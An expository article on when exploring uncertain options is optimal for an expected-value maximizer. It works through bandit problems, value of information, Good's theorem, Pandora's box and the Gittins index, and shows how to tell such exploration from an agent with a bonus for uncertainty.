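# When Exploring the Unknown Is Optimal for an Expected-Value Maximizer, and How to Tell It from a Distorted Objective

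## What does it mean to seek uncertainty while maximizing expected reward?

An expected-value maximizer is an agent that ranks its plans by the total reward it expects from each. The agent may be a gambler, a clinic that assigns treatments, or anything else that makes choices and receives payoffs. Reward is the payoff, in whatever unit the problem uses. The expected reward of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected reward of 3. An expected-value maximizer is indifferent between that ticket and a certain payment of 3, because uncertainty itself doesn't affect its ranking.

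An agent that maximizes expected reward will sometimes pick an option it knows little about over one with a higher expected immediate payoff, because what it learns can improve its later choices. Someone who saw only the choice could easily mistake it for a preference for uncertainty itself.

### Rewards over time and the bandit problem

A plan that covers several choices needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) attach a weight to each stage. If the first n stages have weight 1 and all later ones have weight 0, the agent has a finite horizon, where the horizon is the number of choices left. If each weight is a constant fraction γ of the one before, the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. A discounting agent therefore has an effective horizon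 of about 1/(1−γ) choices, here ten, although the game never formally ends.

The standard setting for studying such choices is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") whose payoff distributions it only partly knows, and it learns about an arm only by choosing it. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave a version with two coins of unknown bias. A player has n tosses, may use either coin for each, and receives $1 for every head. Robbins stressed that the player never has to announce which coin is better, so the only problem is how to allocate the tosses.

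Even a crude use of past results helps. Robbins found that staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails costs at most about 17 cents per toss over a long run, compared with knowing the better coin from the start. The worst case for picking one coin at random and sticking to it is an expected loss of 50 cents per toss.

Robbins judged rules by how they perform against every possible pair of coins. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the coins' possible biases before the first toss. After each toss, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to get its posterior. A plan is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected total reward under the prior, including the reward earned while learning.

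### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the agent holds two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second has an unknown chance of heads, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The agent gives the next toss of either coin a 0.5 probability of heads, so if there is only one toss, it has no reason to prefer either coin.

After a hundred tosses, the fair coin is as unpredictable as before, but the agent knows the bent coin's chance of heads to within roughly ten percentage points. Uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as the bent coin's bias, is called epistemic uncertainty, and observation can reduce it. The randomness of single tosses is outcome noise, which remains however much the agent learns.

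The payoff of a single toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) has a variance of 1/4 with either coin. For the fair coin, all of that variance is outcome noise, while for the bent coin, 1/12 comes from not knowing the bias and 1/6 from noise. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, makes the same separation in a model with Gaussian distributions. The agent's uncertainty about an arm's average payoff has a variance that shrinks with each observation, while single payoffs vary around that average with a fixed variance of 1.

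Only epistemic uncertainty can give an expected-value maximizer a reason to try something. Noise alone doesn't change expected reward or give the agent information it could use later.

### A fixed payment against an unknown option

Now replace the fair coin with a plain payment. One option pays 1 with an unknown probability, all values between 0 and 1 being equally likely, and otherwise pays 0. The other always pays 0.55. This is a case of the problem Berry and Fristedt studied, in which the agent knows one arm and not the other. (They let the known arm pay out at random too, but a sure 0.55 and a 55% chance of 1 are worth the same to an expected-value maximizer.)

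With one round left, the agent takes the option worth 0.55, because the unknown option's success rate averages 0.5 under the prior, which makes its expected payoff 0.50.

With two rounds left, the agent has to consider what it would learn from a first try. Suppose someone plays each machine once in a large collection whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A machine with a rate of 0.9 is nine times as likely to pay as one with a rate of 0.1, so the machines that paid are mostly good ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by the probability of success, θ, which gives a posterior density of 2θ after normalizing. Its mean is the integral of 2θ² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. By symmetry, a failure lowers the estimate to 1/3.

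A flat prior is a Beta distribution, and updating it on successes and failures always gives another Beta distribution. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(s+1, f+1), and the estimated success rate is (s+1)/(s+f+2). Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, uses this pairing of binary payoffs with Beta distributions, which is convenient because two counts contain everything the agent has learned about an arm. One success in one try and seven successes in ten give the same estimate, 2/3, but the standard deviation of the posterior is about 0.24 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

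In the two-round game the agent has six possible plans.

| First round | Second round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Fixed payment | 1.10 |
| Fixed payment | Unknown option | 1.05 |
| Unknown option | Unknown option, whatever happened | 1.00 |
| Unknown option | Fixed payment, whatever happened | 1.05 |
| Unknown option | Unknown after a failure, fixed after a success | 0.94 |
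| Unknown option | Unknown after a success, fixed after a failure | 1.108 |

The last plan is the best, and its value is

0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

The first 0.5 is the expected payoff of the trial itself. The second term covers the half of cases in which the trial succeeds. The agent then estimates the success rate at 2/3, which is higher than 0.55, so it stays with the uncertain option. In the other half, the estimate drops to 1/3, so the agent goes back to the fixed payment.

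The trial lowers expected reward in the first round by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.50, but raises it in the second round by about 0.058, from 0.55 to about 0.608. That gain is the value of information, the increase in expected reward from choosing after an observation instead of before it. The gain is only just larger than the first-round loss, so a slightly higher fixed payment would reverse the decision.

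The gain comes from the agent's ability to act differently after a good result than after a bad one, not from optimism. Before the trial, the agent expects its later estimate to be 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. If it tries the unknown option and then ignores the result, as in the fourth row of the table, the trial is a pure loss. If the fair coin replaces the unknown option, the best plan that starts with it is also worth only 1.05, because the result of flipping a coin already known to be fair changes nothing in the second round.

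The order also matters. Taking the fixed payment first and experimenting afterwards yields 1.05, because no later choice is left for the experiment's result to improve. Berry and Fristedt prove more generally that, for a broad class of stage weights including the finite horizon and constant discounting, an optimal player never leaves the known arm after choosing it. The player learns nothing from the known arm, so waiting gives no new reason to experiment.

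The value of knowledge depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it counts second-round reward at less than 6/7 of its full value, the gain of 0.058 no longer makes up for the 0.05 lost by exploring, and it takes the fixed payment from the start. With ten rounds and no discounting, a single trial followed by a permanent decision is worth about 5.98, against 5.50 for taking the fixed payment throughout, and an agent that kept adjusting as results came in would do at least as well. Jacko notes that in the research traditions that grew up around this problem, the horizon or the discount factor implicitly sets the weight of learning against earning.

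The table comes from dynamic programming, which solves the last round first and then works backwards. The number of possible histories grows quickly with more rounds and more unknown arms, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) calls the exact solution intractable in most cases. Jacko disputes this at least for two arms with binary payoffs, where a computer can exactly solve far larger problems than most researchers assume.

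### Origins

The problem goes back to Thompson (1933), who defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action until more came in, in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. As Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, Thompson wanted to divide patients between two treatments so that fewer would receive the worse one. Robbins, apparently unaware of this work, posed the problem again in 1952. In 1956, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved the case of one known and one unknown arm over a finite horizon, and Bellman solved it with discounting. Both solutions compare the known arm with a critical number, or index, computed for the unknown one. In 1974, Gittins and Jones extended the idea to any number of independent arms under discounting, and showed that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The index became known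 as the Gittins index. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), describes an unknown arm's index as the known arm that would leave a player indifferent between the two.

### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose an agent passes up an option with a known expected reward of 0.55 and picks the unknown option. The agent may care only about expected total reward, and accept a small loss now because it expects to gain more later by using what it learns. Or it may have a distorted objective, one that gives uncertainty or information weight beyond its effect on expected reward.

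The two can be hard to tell apart. An agent of the second kind might add a bonus of 0.1 to its reward whenever it picks an option whose success rate it does not know. In the two-round game, it tries the unknown option first. It stays after a success, because 2/3 plus 0.1 is more than 0.55, and leaves after a failure, because 1/3 plus 0.1 is less. The expected-value maximizer makes the same choices, so no run of the two-round game could distinguish them.

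The two agents choose differently when one round is left and neither has tried the unknown option. The expected-value maximizer takes the 0.55, because nothing it learned could affect a later choice. The agent with the bonus values the unknown option at 0.60 and picks it, giving up 0.05 of expected reward for information it can't use. If they faced a hundred such machines in turn, each for a single round and none informative about the others, the agent with the bonus would give up 5 units in expectation, while the expected-value maximizer would never choose the unknown option.

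The difference affects when an agent stops exploring, which matters to anyone who relies on its choices or has to predict them. An expected-value maximizer stops when learning more has no further use, either because few decisions remain or because no likely result would change its choice. An agent that values uncertainty for itself may continue past either point. How long it continues depends on what kind of uncertainty earns the bonus. A bonus for epistemic uncertainty fades as evidence comes in, while one for noise in the outcomes can last indefinitely.

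A bonus for uncertainty does not by itself prove that an objective is distorted. Many practical bandit programs use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each arm by its average payoff so far plus a margin that is larger for arms the program has seldom tried. Lattimore points out that as the end of the game approaches, an arm's Gittins index falls toward its observed average, while its UCB score grows. UCB can therefore favor a little-tried arm near the end when a Bayes-optimal player would not. But its designers adopted the margin to earn reward over a long run with little computation, and Lattimore cites proofs that in the long run UCB does about as well as any rule that has to handle every possible set of arms.

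## When is information worth its price?

The trial in the two-round game was worth 0.058. The general formula covers any signal, that is, anything the agent might observe before it chooses:

value of information = E[ max over a of E(reward from a | signal) ] − max over a of E(reward from a)

Here a runs over the available actions, and E is an average weighted by the agent's present probabilities. The first term takes the expected reward of the best action for each possible signal and averages it over the signals. The second term is the expected reward of the best action chosen without the signal. In the two-round game, the terms are 0.608 and 0.55.

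Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out this quantity for business decisions under the name "expected value of sample information". They compared it with the expected value of perfect information, the gain from learning the unknown fact exactly. An agent that knew the machine's success rate θ would receive the larger of θ and 0.55, which averages about 0.651. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.101 for one later choice. One trial provides more than half of that gain, and a second would raise the total only to 0.067.

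The value of perfect information is the most any experiment can be worth, so an agent can reject an experiment that costs more without working out what it might reveal. For an experiment that costs less, Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract its expected cost from the value of its information to get the net gain. This requires measuring cost and reward in the same unit. In the bandit problem they already are, because the cost of a trial is the reward the agent gives up by making it.

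### Why a free signal cannot lower expected reward

Suppose the signal is free. The agent could ignore it and take the action that looks best now, which has the same expected reward as choosing immediately. But for each possible signal, the best action given that signal is, by the agent's own estimate, at least as good as that action. Averaged over all signals, choosing after seeing the signal is therefore at least as good as choosing now.

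In symbols, let g(k, a) be the probability of signal k multiplied by the expected reward from action a given that signal. The claim is then

Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a).

The action can vary with k on the left side but must be the same for every k on the right. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof in this form.

Others had the idea before Good. L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954, and Graves (1989) credits both him and Good in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a neglected forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. The earliest of these versions may be Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page manuscript from the 1920s published decades after his death.

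The guarantee holds on average over the agent's own beliefs, not in every case. If a machine's true success rate is 0.3, a free trial fails with probability 0.7, and the agent takes the fixed payment of 0.55 as it would have done anyway. With probability 0.3 the trial succeeds, and the agent switches to the machine, which is worth only 0.3. The trial therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.075. A loss like this occurs with every machine whose rate is between 0 and 0.55, which is more than half of them under the flat prior. The trial is still worth having because the gains from machines with higher rates outweigh these losses on average.

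The proof also needs several assumptions, which Skyrms makes explicit.

- The act of observing must not change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure of it by lighting it.
- The agent must expect to learn correctly and then to act on what it learned. Someone who knows that he always picks the worst option after studying the evidence has reason to avoid the evidence.
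- The agent must rate an action by what the action brings about, not by what it is a sign of.

The last assumption excludes evidential decision theory, in which an agent rates an action by the reward it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that such an agent can refuse free information. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box alone. The agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable about agents who look. An evidential agent declines to look because it knows that it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

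Graves extends Good's result to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Skyrms shows that the result holds if the agent trusts its own future beliefs, meaning that it would adopt them now if it learned what they would be. The result depends more on the agent having precise probabilities. An agent's beliefs are imprecise if, for example, it will say only that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result fails for such agents, at least under the existing decision theories for them that its authors find plausible.

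None of these exceptions applies to an expected-value maximizer in a bandit problem. It has a single prior, it updates by Bayes' rule, and trying a machine does not change it. So if the maximizer turns down information, the reason must be the expected reward it would give up by gathering it.

### What makes information worth paying for

The value of information can't be negative, but it can be zero. Skyrms notes that this happens when the same action is best after every possible result, or when the agent is already sure what the result will be.

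Suppose the unknown machine's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the alternative still pays 0.55. Learning the exact rate would remove all of the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the machine, but it would be worth nothing, because no rate in that range would make the agent give up the alternative. One trial of the original machine, with rates from 0 to 1, is worth 0.058, even though it leaves most of the uncertainty in place (the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the rate falls only from 0.29 to 0.24).

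The decision analyst Ronald Howard used a firm's sealed bid for a contract to show that resolving one uncertainty can be worth much more than resolving another. Suppose the firm's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the firm's best bid is 1.25, and its expected profit is 0.28. If it learned the lowest rival bid, it could bid just under it, or stay out when that bid was too low, and its expected profit would double to 0.56. If it learned its own cost instead, it would change its bid, but its expected profit would rise only to 0.29.

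The agent must also be able to change its choice after seeing the signal. If trying the machine meant losing the fixed payment for good, the trial in the two-round game would lower the expected total from 1.10 to 1.00.

Finally, the gain has to exceed the cost, and the gain grows with the number of times the agent can use what it learned. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one. If the decision affects N patients, the gain from a higher cure rate is multiplied by N, while the main downside of further testing is its effect on the number of patients cured during the test.

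The same calculation works for the unknown machine. Let the fixed payment be c, somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3, and let n rounds remain after a single trial. The trial costs c − 1/2. Half the time it succeeds, and the agent then earns an extra 2/3 − c in each later round. If the agent makes one trial and then settles on an option for good, the trial pays when

n × ½ × (2/3 − c) > c − ½.

| Rounds left after the trial | One trial pays if the fixed payment is below |
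|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 |
| 9 | 0.636 |
| 99 | 0.663 |
| Unlimited, without discounting | 0.667 |

With more rounds, the agent should be willing to give up a larger fixed payment to explore, but never one larger than 2/3. Above that, one success isn't enough to change the agent's choice, so the information adds nothing in any later round, however many there are.

### Pandora's box

These calculations treat each piece of information as if it were the last one the agent could get, which can rank the options in the wrong order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the classic demonstration. A searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a fee for opening it. She knows the probabilities of the possible rewards in each box, and she learns nothing about the others from opening one. She can stop at any point, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

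Scully and Terenin (2025) give a small example in *The Gittins Index*. The agent has already opened a box that holds 10. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 1 to open.

Opening either box is better than stopping now, because the agent keeps the 10 if the box turns out to be empty. Opening box 1 and then stopping is worth ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11, and opening box 2 and then stopping is worth ⅕ × 18 + ⅘ × 10 − 1 = 10.6. Without the 10 to fall back on, box 1 would be worth 7 − 1 = 6 on average, and box 2 would be worth 3.6 − 1 = 2.6.

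One-step lookahead is the rule that picks the option with the largest expected gain on the assumption that the agent stops right afterwards. Here it opens box 1, for a gain of 1 against 0.6. If the agent finds the 14, it stops, because opening box 2 as well would bring its expected total down to 13.8. If box 1 is empty, it opens box 2. This plan is worth

½ × 14 + ½ × 10.6 − 1 = 11.3.

Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, is worth

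⅕ × 18 + ⅘ × 11 − 1 = 11.4.

Scully and Terenin report that this second plan is the best of all. Comparing the four possible cases side by side makes the reason easier to see. The last two columns show what the agent ends up with after paying the fees.

| What the boxes hold | Probability | Box 1 first | Box 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in either | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 in box 1 only | 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
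| 18 in box 2 only | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |
| 14 in box 1, 18 in box 2 | 0.1 | 13 | 17 |
| Average | | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Starting with box 1 often saves a fee because that box is more likely to hold a prize. But when both boxes hold a prize, an agent that starts with box 1 stops at 14 and never finds the 18. One-step lookahead doesn't account for this loss because it compares each box only with the 10 in hand.

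The gap between one-step lookahead and the best plan is 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite a construction by Singla in which it can be arbitrarily large.

### Reservation values

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, the reward in hand at which the agent would expect to gain nothing by opening that box and then stopping. For box 1, z satisfies ½ × (14 − z) = 1, so z = 12. For box 2, ⅕ × (18 − z) = 1, so z = 13. The optimal rule is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best reward found is higher than the reservation value of every box still closed. In the example, the agent opens box 2 first.

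Surprisingly, this works even though each reservation value is calculated from one box alone, as if the agent would stop after opening it. One-step lookahead makes the same assumption, but it compares the box with what the agent has now, whereas the reservation value is how much the agent would need to have already for the box to no longer be worth opening.

Weitzman proved the rule by showing that any plan that opens a lower-valued box first can be improved. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), almost forty years passed before Kleinberg and colleagues found a new way to interpret the rule. A similar argument replaces the fees with a side deal.

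Suppose an investor pays the fee for box 1 and receives whatever the agent collects from that box above 12. If the agent always keeps the 14 when it finds it, the investor gets 2 half the time, which on average exactly covers the fee of 1. A second investor pays the fee for box 2 and receives anything above 13, which is 5 one time in five and again covers the fee on average. The agent can open both boxes for free, but it gets at most 12 from box 1 and 13 from box 2.

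The investors never profit on average, so no plan can be worth more than the average of the best capped amount. That amount is 13 with probability 0.2, 12 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.4, which averages 11.4. Opening box 2 first reaches this limit. If the agent opens box 1 first and finds the 14, it stops with a capped 12, although one time in five box 2 would have given it 13. The agent misses the 13 in this way with probability 0.1 and loses 1 when it does, which accounts for the whole difference between the plans. Opening box 2 anyway doesn't help, because whenever the agent then takes the 18, the investor in box 1 has paid the fee for nothing.

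The reservation value z does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. Weitzman points out that moving probability among outcomes below z leaves z unchanged. If box 2 held 9 instead of nothing when it failed, its average would rise from 3.6 to 10.8, but its reservation value would still be 13. Making the good outcomes larger but rarer, with the same average, can raise the reservation value. For boxes that either hold a prize or are empty, the reservation value is the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. If two such boxes have the same expected net gain, the agent should first open the one less likely to hold a prize.

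An observer could easily mistake this for a liking for risk, especially in Weitzman's own example. A company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, costs 15 and takes one period to develop. Omega saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs 20 and takes two periods. With interest at 10 percent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone only 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, faster and less variable, and it has the higher average. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, so a company that cared only about expected value would start with omega.

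*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* explains this kind of result by saying that opening the riskier box gives the searcher more information about what to do next. That explanation doesn't seem to fit Scully and Terenin's case, because the agent stops if it finds a prize and continues if it doesn't, whichever box it opens first. Box 1 is also harder to predict, since its contents are a coin flip while box 2 is empty four times in five. An agent given a bonus for resolving the most uncertainty would therefore open box 1 first, even though opening box 2 first is better.

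Weitzman warned that his rule does not generalize easily. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be the right choice, at 11 against 10.6. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the order and the stopping point can change if the agent may take a box without looking inside. The order could also change if a box paid out during the search. Bandit arms do pay while the agent learns about them, and for them the Gittins index takes the place of the reservation value.

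### Signals that pay only in combination

Weitzman's boxes are independent, and opening one reveals everything in it. Without those conditions, one-step measures can fail more badly, by assigning no value to the first step of a worthwhile plan.

Suppose a prize of 1 is in the left drawer if two face-down cards have the same color, and in the right drawer if they don't. Each card is independently red or black with equal probability. Turning over one card leaves the chances at 50–50, so one card is worth nothing by itself. Turning over both reveals where the prize is and raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. If each card costs 0.1 to turn, buying both gives a net gain of 0.3, but an agent that uses one-step lookahead never buys the first.

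Repeated trials of a single machine can work the same way. Suppose the fixed payment is 0.70. Under the flat prior, one success raises the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.70, so a single trial is worth nothing however many rounds remain. Two successes in a row raise the estimate to 3/4. This happens with probability 1/3, and the agent then gains an expected 0.05 in every later round.

One plan is to try the machine, try it again only if the first trial succeeds, and keep using it only if both trials succeed. The first trial costs 0.20. The second costs 0.033 and happens half the time, so the expected cost is about 0.217. The expected gain is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, for each later round. The plan has a higher expected value than taking the fixed payment throughout if more than 13 rounds remain after the two trials. With 100 remaining, the difference is about 1.45.

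The first trial gives up 0.20, and no result from it alone could have made the machine look better than the fixed payment. An observer judging the agent by its choices, and valuing each trial separately, would conclude that it was giving up reward for useless information, when the first trial was useful in combination with the second.

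## How much extra will an optimal bandit player pay for an uncertain option?

Trials can be worth more together than separately, so the agent needs a single value for the unknown machine that includes the option to keep playing while the results are good and to leave when they aren't.

The Gittins index is that value, the fixed payment per round at which an optimal player is indifferent between taking it and starting on the uncertain arm with the right to quit. The player starts on the arm if the payment offered is below the index and takes the payment if it is above. As in the earlier games, a player who quits never returns to the arm, so the player only has to plan when to quit.

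An arm's exploration premium is the amount by which its index exceeds its expected immediate payoff. An optimal player will give up at most this much expected reward in the current round to try the arm instead of taking the fixed payment.

### Indifference payments in short games

Suppose a machine's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative is a fixed payment λ. With one round left, the machine is worth its expected payoff, so the index is 1/2 and the premium is zero.

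With two rounds left, the player tries the machine and stays only after a success. Compared with taking λ throughout, the player gains 1/2 − λ on average in the first round (a loss if λ is above 1/2) and, half the time, another 2/3 − λ in the second. The player is indifferent when

(1/2 − λ) + ½ × (2/3 − λ) = 0,

which gives λ = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three rounds left, the best plan near the point of indifference is to quit at the first failure. The machine succeeds twice in a row with probability 1/3, and the player then estimates its rate at 3/4. The condition becomes

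(1/2 − λ) + ½ × (2/3 − λ) + ⅓ × (3/4 − λ) = 0,

so λ = 13/22, or about 0.591. Quitting at the first failure is right at this payment. After an immediate failure the machine's index for the two remaining rounds is only 3/8, and after a success and a failure its expected payoff in the last round is 1/2.

The last equation can be rearranged as λ = (13/12) ÷ (11/6). The numerator is the expected number of successes under this plan, and the denominator is the expected number of rounds the player spends on the machine. This suggests another definition of the index, which also covers discounting:

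index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted reward before stopping] / E[discounted number of rounds before stopping].

A stopping rule determines when the player quits, using only the results so far, and it must allow at least one play. The two definitions agree because following a stopping rule and then taking λ is better than taking λ from the start whenever the arm pays more than λ per discounted round before the player quits. The payment at which the best rule only breaks even is therefore the highest ratio that any rule achieves.

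Other rules do worse in the three-round game. Playing all three rounds whatever happens averages 1.5 successes in 3 rounds, a ratio of 0.5. Quitting after an initial failure but otherwise playing to the end averages 7/6 successes in an expected 2 rounds, a ratio of 0.583.

### How the premium grows with the horizon

Longer games give the player more rounds to use a good discovery. The table shows the index of the untried machine. The undiscounted values come from working backwards as above. For discounting over an infinite horizon, the value at γ = 0.9 comes from a table in Weber's talk *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, and the value at γ = 0.99 comes from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

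| Horizon | Expected payoff | Exploration premium | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 rounds | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.556 |
| 3 rounds | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.591 |
| 4 rounds | 0.500 | 0.116 | 0.616 |
| 5 rounds | 0.500 | 0.136 | 0.636 |
| 10 rounds | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.698 |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.703 |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.370 | 0.870 |

The index at γ = 0.9 is close to the index for ten actual rounds, which fits an effective horizon of ten. At γ = 0.99, an expected-value maximizer would turn down a sure 0.86 per round to start on a machine with an expected payout of 0.50.

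A patient player also tolerates more failures. Suppose the fixed payment is 0.55 again. At γ = 0.9, one failure lowers the machine's index to 0.500, and the player leaves. At γ = 0.99, the index is still 0.701 after one failure and 0.567 after two, so the player tries a third time. After two failures it estimates the success rate at 1/4, so it gives up 0.30 of expected reward on the third try. A third failure lowers the index to 0.470, and the player takes the fixed payment.

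The premium shrinks as the player gathers evidence, even when the expected payoff stays the same. In each row below, the player has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, so the expected payoff is always 0.5.

| Results so far | Premium at γ = 0.9 | Premium at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.370 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.135 | 0.284 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.101 | 0.231 |
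| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.058 | 0.150 |

These values are easier to calculate than is often thought. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) describes a method that starts with a trial value of λ, works backwards to find whether the arm is worth starting at that payment, and then halves the range in which the index can lie. On one desktop processor, it took just over four minutes to calculate the indices for 5,151 states of an arm with binary payoffs, to an accuracy of 0.0001.

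Edwards starts the search from two bounds that also show where the premium comes from. The lower bound assumes that the player makes one trial and then decides for good. For the untried machine it is 0.636 at γ = 0.9 and 0.663 at γ = 0.99, the same thresholds as for a single trial with 9 and 99 rounds to follow. The upper bound assumes that one play reveals the success rate θ exactly. The player is then indifferent when

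(1/2 − λ) + γ/(1 − γ) × E[max(θ − λ, 0)] = 0.

Under the flat prior, the expectation is (1 − λ)²/2, which gives a perfect-learning index of 0.760 at γ = 0.9 and 0.909 at γ = 0.99. The true index at γ = 0.99 is 0.870, much closer to the perfect-learning value than to the single-trial value, so most of a patient player's premium comes from being able to keep experimenting.

### Many uncertain arms

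With several unknown arms, the fallback is another arm that the player might also want to explore, rather than a fixed payment. The Gittins index theorem shows that the player can still evaluate each arm separately. An optimal player calculates each arm's index as if the only alternative were a fixed payment, and in each round plays the arm with the highest index.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

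- The arms are independent, so results from one carry no information about another.
- The player plays one arm per round.
- An arm that the player leaves alone stays exactly as it was.
- The player maximizes expected reward over an infinite horizon, discounted by the same factor γ each round.

The theorem makes the calculation far smaller. For an approximate solution that looks 100 rounds ahead with three treatments, formulas from Villar and colleagues give about 1.1 billion steps for ordinary dynamic programming and about 4,900 with the index. The index calculation takes the same number of steps however many treatments there are, and new treatments can join partway through a trial.

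An optimal player often picks an arm with a lower estimated payoff. In an example of Weber's with γ = 0.9, one drug has cured one patient out of three, and another has cured five out of eleven. Under flat priors the estimated cure rates are 0.400 and 0.462. Their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the player should give the next patient the first drug. Its premium is 0.116, against 0.054 for the drug with more evidence behind it. (Weber's slides print the estimates as 3/7 and 7/15, but the entries in the table match priors and results that give 2/5 and 6/13.)

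### A proof that treats the index as a price

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives one of the most intuitive of the theorem's several proofs. Suppose a casino charges a gambler for each play of an arm, and the gambler may stop at any time. The fair charge is the highest at which the gambler would still be willing to start. It equals the Gittins index, because paying λ to play costs as much as giving up a fixed payment of λ.

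The casino first sets the charge at the fair charge. After good results, the arm's index may rise above the charge, and the gambler keeps playing at an expected profit. After bad results, the index may fall below the charge, and the gambler would rather quit. The casino then lowers the charge to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue. Weber calls the current charge the prevailing charge, and it always equals the lowest index the arm has had so far.

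For the untried machine at γ = 0.9, the charge starts at 0.703. A success raises the index to 0.800 but leaves the charge at 0.703. If a failure follows, both drop to 0.635.

The gambler now chooses among several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. No strategy has an expected discounted reward above its expected discounted charges, because the casino lowers a charge only enough to keep the game fair. The gambler breaks even by never leaving an arm while its index is above its charge, since leaving then would give up expected profit needed to cover earlier losses.

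The gambler produces the largest discounted total of charges by always playing the arm with the highest prevailing charge. An arm's charges never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results, not on when the gambler plays it. Discounting makes earlier charges count for more, so the total is largest when the highest charges come first.

Always playing the arm with the highest index meets both requirements. As long as an arm's index is above its charge, the charge doesn't change and remains the highest, so the gambler stays. The gambler therefore earns, on average, the largest total of charges any plan could produce. No other plan can earn more, since its average reward is at most its average total charges. The investors in the Pandora's box argument played much the same role as the casino.

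The proof depends on unplayed arms not changing. If an arm's index could fall while the gambler played other arms, its charge would depend on when the gambler played it, and playing the arm with the highest charge first might no longer give the largest total.

### Uncertainty about the mean, not noise

The success rate of an arm with binary payoffs determines both its average payoff and its noise, but with Gaussian payoffs the two can be set separately. Suppose the agent's beliefs about an arm's average payoff have mean μ and standard deviation σ (epistemic uncertainty), and single payoffs vary around the true average with standard deviation s (outcome noise).

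With two rounds left, the premium has a simple form. One payoff will change the agent's estimate by a random amount with standard deviation σ²/√(σ² + s²), and solving the indifference condition gives

premium = 0.276 × σ²/√(σ² + s²).

The number 0.276 is the value of x at which x equals the average of max(Z − x, 0) for a standard normal Z.

| Uncertainty about the average (σ) | Outcome noise (s) | Two-round premium |
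|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.494 |
| 0 | Any positive amount | 0 |

Noise adds no premium when the agent already knows the average, and it lowers the premium when the agent is uncertain about it, because each payoff then provides less information. In the limit of extreme noise, the index falls to the expected payoff because the agent learns nothing in the time available. With no noise, one play reveals the average exactly, and the premium is as large as it can be for that σ and horizon.

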